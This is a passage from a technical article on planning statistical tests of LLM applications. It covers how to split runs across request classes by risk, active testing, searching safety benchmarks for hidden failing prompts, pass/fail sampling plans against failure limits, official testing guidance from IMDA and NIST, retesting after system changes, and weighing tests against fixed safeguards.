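The formula requires failure rates that the test hasn't measured yet, so the tester has to start with a small pilot round. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese LLMs, first tests each model on 5% of the questions in every class, then divides the rest of the budget based on the variation in those results. It also divides each class's weight by the square root of the cost per run, so a class whose runs cost four times as much gets half as many runs.

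Pilot runs can be badly misleading when failures are rare. In 100 pilot runs on account access, the chance of seeing no failures is 61%. If that happened, the tester would estimate a failure rate of zero, and the formula would assign no further runs to the most dangerous class. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) guards against this by setting a minimum number of samples for each class and a minimum value for the estimated variance.

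Another simple remedy is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each class's pilot results. Suppose that 100 pilot runs per class produce one failure on general questions, two on refunds and none on account access. The estimated failure rates become 2.0%, 2.9% and 1.0%, and account access gets 85% of the runs, close to the ideal 83%.

The guessed rates can be rough because the formula uses their square roots. If the tester's guess for account access is a quarter of the true rate, the standard error of the total harm rises by only about 3%. An error in severity matters more because the formula doesn't take its square root. With a severity of 200 instead of 2,000, account access would get about 3,260 runs and refunds 5,820.

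### Choosing which answers to grade

Grading sometimes costs more than running the model, for example when a doctor has to read every answer. Active testing chooses which answers to grade so that a small number of them gives a good estimate of the average over the whole set. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a cheap second model to predict where the tested model will do badly. They select those questions for grading more often, then weight the results to correct for the uneven selection, as in importance sampling. On text-classification tasks, this typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with grading the same number of random questions. It did worse in one case where many of the answer keys were wrong.

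Those tasks have a short list of possible answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same weighting to models that write free-form answers, and it did no better than choosing questions at random. The trouble comes from questions that look easy based on the cheap model's output but that the tested model gets wrong. The method rarely picks these, so each one it picks gets a very large weight.

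Their own method avoids such weights by sorting the questions into five groups. A cheaper model answers each question ten times, and questions with more disagreement among its answers go into higher groups. The method then uses a version of Neyman allocation, with the cheaper model's agreement in place of the unknown $p$, and grades at least one answer from every group. On four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than random choice for the same precision, with an average of 22.9%. On a set of difficult science questions, 22 graded answers gave the same precision as 30 chosen at random.

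These savings are modest, partly because the method stays close to proportional allocation. It adds 0.75 to each group's $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is at most 0.5, so no group gets more than about 1.7 times as many grades per question as another. Knowing the tested model's variation exactly would have helped only slightly more. On one benchmark, the guessed values reduced the squared error to 83.7% of what random choice gives, and the true values reduced it to 82.8%.

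*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that can divide a grading budget in proportion to group size, by Neyman allocation, or by cost, so testers don't have to program these methods themselves.

### Finding failures that a short test missed

Active testing aims for an accurate average, and an average can be accurate while most of the prompts that can fail remain unknown. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show how large the difference can be. They ran all 5,694 prompts of the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH five times each on two small models, then 150 times each in a separate experiment:

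| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in the 5-run test | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers in the 150-run test | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed all 5 runs but failed in the 150-run test | 790 | 214 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but about half of the Qwen prompts that failed in the longer test had looked safe in the shorter one.

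Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of computation, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail. They trained a program on the results of the five-run test, using 1,024 numbers that represent each prompt's meaning and 35 simple features such as length and readability. To make the test fair, they scored each prompt with a version of the program trained only on prompts from other categories.

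The researchers then took the 10% of apparently safe prompts with the highest scores. For Qwen, 201 of these 493 prompts (41%) failed at least once in 150 runs, compared with 16% of all the apparently safe prompts. Follow-up testing of the top 10% found 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma.

A much simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice for Qwen, compared with 2.5 times for the trained program. A tester without machine-learning experience could therefore start by looking for prompts that resemble known failures. Ranking prompts by length did worse than random choice for Qwen.

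The results on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, were too sparse to show much. With no safety instructions, the top 10% of prompts contained 3 of Qwen's 21 hidden failures.

Choosing prompts at random is a weak baseline in this comparison, because it also gives every chosen prompt 150 runs. The first few runs on a prompt are more likely to reveal its first failure than the last few, so spreading the same number of runs over all the prompts finds more hidden failures. If these failures all had a probability of 2%, giving 150 runs to a random tenth of the prompts would find about 9.5% of the failures, while giving 15 runs to every prompt would find 26%, about as many as the ranking found for Qwen. The best approach is probably to give more runs to the high-scoring prompts and a few to the rest. A tester can also stop running a prompt after its first failure, since the aim is only to find out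 whether it can fail.

The automatic grader's mistakes make the results less certain. One of the researchers scored 200 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and agreed with it on 80% of them. The researcher judged about a fifth of the answers it had flagged to be acceptable. A single false alarm is enough to make a safe prompt look unsafe, as with the requests that Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 times, so people should read the flagged answers before acting on them.

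The method also ignores severity. A slightly weak refusal counts as much as working instructions for a weapon, so the whole follow-up budget could go to mild failures. Multiplying each score by a severity rating would help, although the product wouldn't be a true expected harm because the scores aren't accurate probabilities. Ranking the prompts separately within each severity class avoids that problem.

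Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe, and three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%. Their method also looks for new failing prompts within a fixed benchmark, so it can't find kinds of failure the benchmark leaves out. To find those, a team needs search-based testing, people who try to break the system, or user reports.

### Showing that a failure is below a limit

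To show that a known failure is rarer than a limit, a tester fixes two numbers before the test: the number of runs n and the highest number of failures c that still counts as a pass. A system with failure rate q passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$$

The tester chooses n so that a system exactly at the limit passes no more than 5% of the time. For a limit of 1%, these are some possible plans:

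| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 98% |

The first plan, the rule of three, needs the fewest runs, but it would fail a system 45% of the time even if the system's failure rate were one-fifth of the limit. All four plans protect equally well against passing a bad system, and the larger ones are less likely to fail a good one. A team that expects its system's failure rate to be only slightly below the limit needs many more runs.

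The tester also has to decide in advance when to stop. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs with no failures allowed, sees one, and extends the test to 473 runs with one allowed. After a second failure, the tester extends it again to 628 runs with two allowed. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass at some point about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. To keep the option of extending, the tester can split the 5% between the planned stages. With two stages at 2.5% each, the first needs 368 runs without a failure instead of 299.

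A tester can safely stop early and fail a system once it has more than c failures, because no further run can turn the result into a pass. But when testing stops at a failure, the share of failures so far tends to overstate the true rate, so a tester who also wants an estimate should finish the planned runs.

Repeating the whole test causes a similar problem. Suppose a system at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time. If the team takes the test five times, making changes in between that don't work, the system has a 23% chance of passing at least once. The team should use new requests after each fix, because the fix may work only on the requests in the earlier test.

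### Putting the steps in order

These methods fit into one procedure:

1. List the ways the system can fail for each kind of request, using logs, complaints and past incidents. Include a category for failures nobody has thought of.
2. Rate the severity of each failure before seeing any results, and decide which failures need a limit of their own.
3. Take each request's share of use from the logs. Get a first failure rate from a pilot of perhaps 100 runs per class, or from the previous version of the system.
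4. Rank the failures by the most harm they could plausibly be doing.
5. Test the severe failures against their limits, estimate the total harm, and keep some of the budget for discovery.
6. Update the rates and severities, then divide the next round of runs again.

The fourth step uses the top of each confidence interval so that a dangerous failure doesn't drop to the bottom of the list just because the pilot missed it. The pilot found one failure in general questions, two in refunds and none in account access, and their Wilson intervals reach 5.4%, 7.0% and 3.7% respectively. At those rates, general questions could be causing up to about 4,400 units of harm a month, refunds 25,000 and account access 148,000, so account access ranks first.

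It makes sense to test the limits for severe failures first, because a bad system usually fails such a test quickly. Suppose the company allows one account failure per 100,000 requests of all kinds. Only 2,000 of those requests concern account access, so the limit for that class is 0.05%, and a test that allows no failures takes about 6,000 runs. Assistant C, which fails 0.5% of the time, would have its first failure after about 200 runs on average, and the team could then stop and fix the problem.

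Some runs can serve two aims. If the tester drew the requests at random and the assistant gets through all 6,000 runs, those runs also count towards the estimate of total harm. Runs from a discovery search don't count towards either aim, because the tester chose requests that were likely to make the assistant fail.

A reasonable rule is to continue searching for new failures while the search finds new kinds of severe failure, and to cut back when it mostly finds variations on old ones. No formula gives the right share of testing to devote to this search, because nobody knows how many failures are left to find.

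### What official guidance recommends

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, follows much of the same order. A company first identifies the risks that matter for its application and sets thresholds, then tests, then analyses the failures. The kit suggests judging severity by who could be affected and which other systems the application controls, and likelihood by factors such as human oversight and how open-ended users' requests are. Companies with little money can run the full test once and repeat only a chosen part, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers.

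The kit also recommends "hard-gates", thresholds of zero failures for severe or illegal content that apply however good the average result is. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default target of 95% safe answers, but even one failure on a high-stakes topic requires an investigation.

IMDA acknowledges that an application that passes a hard gate may still produce forbidden content in unusual cases. It suggests testing at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, but even 200 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. IMDA also tells developers to fix and retest until no failures remain, so a pass mainly shows that they have dealt with the failures in that test set.

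Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. A footnote in the paper incorrectly gives the number as roughly 10,000. That many prompts have only a 63% chance of producing such a failure.

The kit tells companies to set thresholds before testing so that they can't adjust the thresholds to fit the results. But it lets them relax a threshold afterwards if they document a reason, such as a new safeguard. It would be safer to treat the safeguard as part of a new system and test that system against the original threshold.

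The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant drafts this year. The January draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It is limited to automated benchmarks, which NIST says can't meet every testing aim. The August draft, announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to the procedure here. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. Pan and colleagues summarise the stages as stating objectives, building tests for the organisation's own setting, taking the measurements and questioning the evidence.

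*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), builds on the January draft. It recommends starting with a small trial and calculating beforehand how many questions the test needs. It also advises using averages to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk, but says that which items to prioritise on a limited budget "remains an open question". It mostly covers tests of what a model can do, where every wrong answer usually counts the same. For tests of harm, one way to prioritise is to weight the runs by severity, though a company has to choose the severity figures itself.

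### When a change voids earlier results

Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever a change affects, and they treat evidence as expired when the documents a system consults change. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part of the system seems to have broken. A team that had changed only the document collection would still need to test for this failure.

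How much to repeat depends on what the change can reach:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model | Everything, including the limits for severe failures |
| A new system prompt | Every class, with most runs on the severe failures |
| A new version of the refund tool | Refund requests, and a small sample of the rest |
| New reference documents | Questions that the system answers from them |
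| A different mix of requests | Nothing, unless the requests within a class have changed too |

A small edit to the prompt can affect requests it doesn't mention, because the model processes the whole prompt before every answer. The effects of changing a tool are usually easier to contain, but an agent might start using the changed tool for other tasks, so it's worth testing a sample of those tasks too.

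When only the mix of requests changes, the tester can reuse the old failure rates with new weights. If account access grows from 2% to 4% of assistant C's requests and general questions fall to 78%, the expected harm rises from 28,000 to about 48,000 a month. But if the extra requests come from fraudsters, the old rate no longer applies because these requests differ from the earlier ones.

Expired results are still useful for planning tests of the new version. The old failure rates are good guesses for the allocation formula, and the old failures are good candidates for the first tests. But the team can't add 3,000 clean runs of the old version to 3,000 of the new one and claim that the new version has passed a 6,000-run test.

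Some changes happen without the team's knowledge. The international network notes that a provider may change how it serves a model, which can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to see in overall scores. IMDA recommends scheduled checks using a small part of the original tests. These checks need few runs and catch large changes, but not small changes in rare failures. If account-access failures doubled from 0.5% to 1%, a check of 200 runs would produce two failures on average instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

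### When to buy a safeguard instead

Testing reduces harm only when somebody acts on the result. The 8,290 runs on account access would make the estimate of assistant C's harm much more precise, but the runs alone would leave the harm at 28,000 units a month. If a fixed rule, such as requiring a code sent to the customer's phone, stopped 90% of the account failures, it would remove 18,000 units of harm a month, whether or not anyone knew the exact failure rate.

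Whether more tests are worth buying depends on whether they could change the decision. Say that the rule costs the equivalent of 5,000 units a month, including the trouble it causes honest customers. With 2,000 account requests a month and 2,000 units of harm per failure, the rule pays for itself if

$$2{,}000 \times p \times 2{,}000 \times 0.9 > 5{,}000$$

or whenever the failure rate p is above about 0.14%. If the team has already seen 10 failures in 2,000 runs, its 95% interval is 0.27% to 0.92%. The whole interval is above the break-even rate, so the team should buy the rule and spend the remaining runs on something else. If the interval had run from 0.05% to 0.5%, more tests might have been worth the money.

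Fixed rules are most attractive for severe, rare failures that code can recognise, because these take the most runs to measure. Removing an agent's permission to delete records takes a few minutes, while showing that it deletes the wrong ones less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a wrong deletion. Pan and colleagues suggest instructing an agent as carefully as a junior employee, but giving it no more authority than an untrusted account and adding checks that it can't waive.

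More testing is the better choice when no simple rule can detect the failure, as when medical advice leaves out an urgent referral. A refund limit, by contrast, can be enforced in code. Rules can also cause harm. If an identity check locks out customers who have lost their phones, the team has to count those lockouts as failures too and test how often they happen.

Adding the rule changes the system, so the team should divide its runs again. With the account failure rate down from 0.5% to 0.05%, the formula assigns about 6,050 of 10,000 runs to account access (down from 8,290), 3,410 to refunds and 540 to general questions. Account access still gets the most runs, but its failures now cause only 2,000 units of harm a month, compared with 7,200 from refund failures, so the next safeguard should probably be for refunds.
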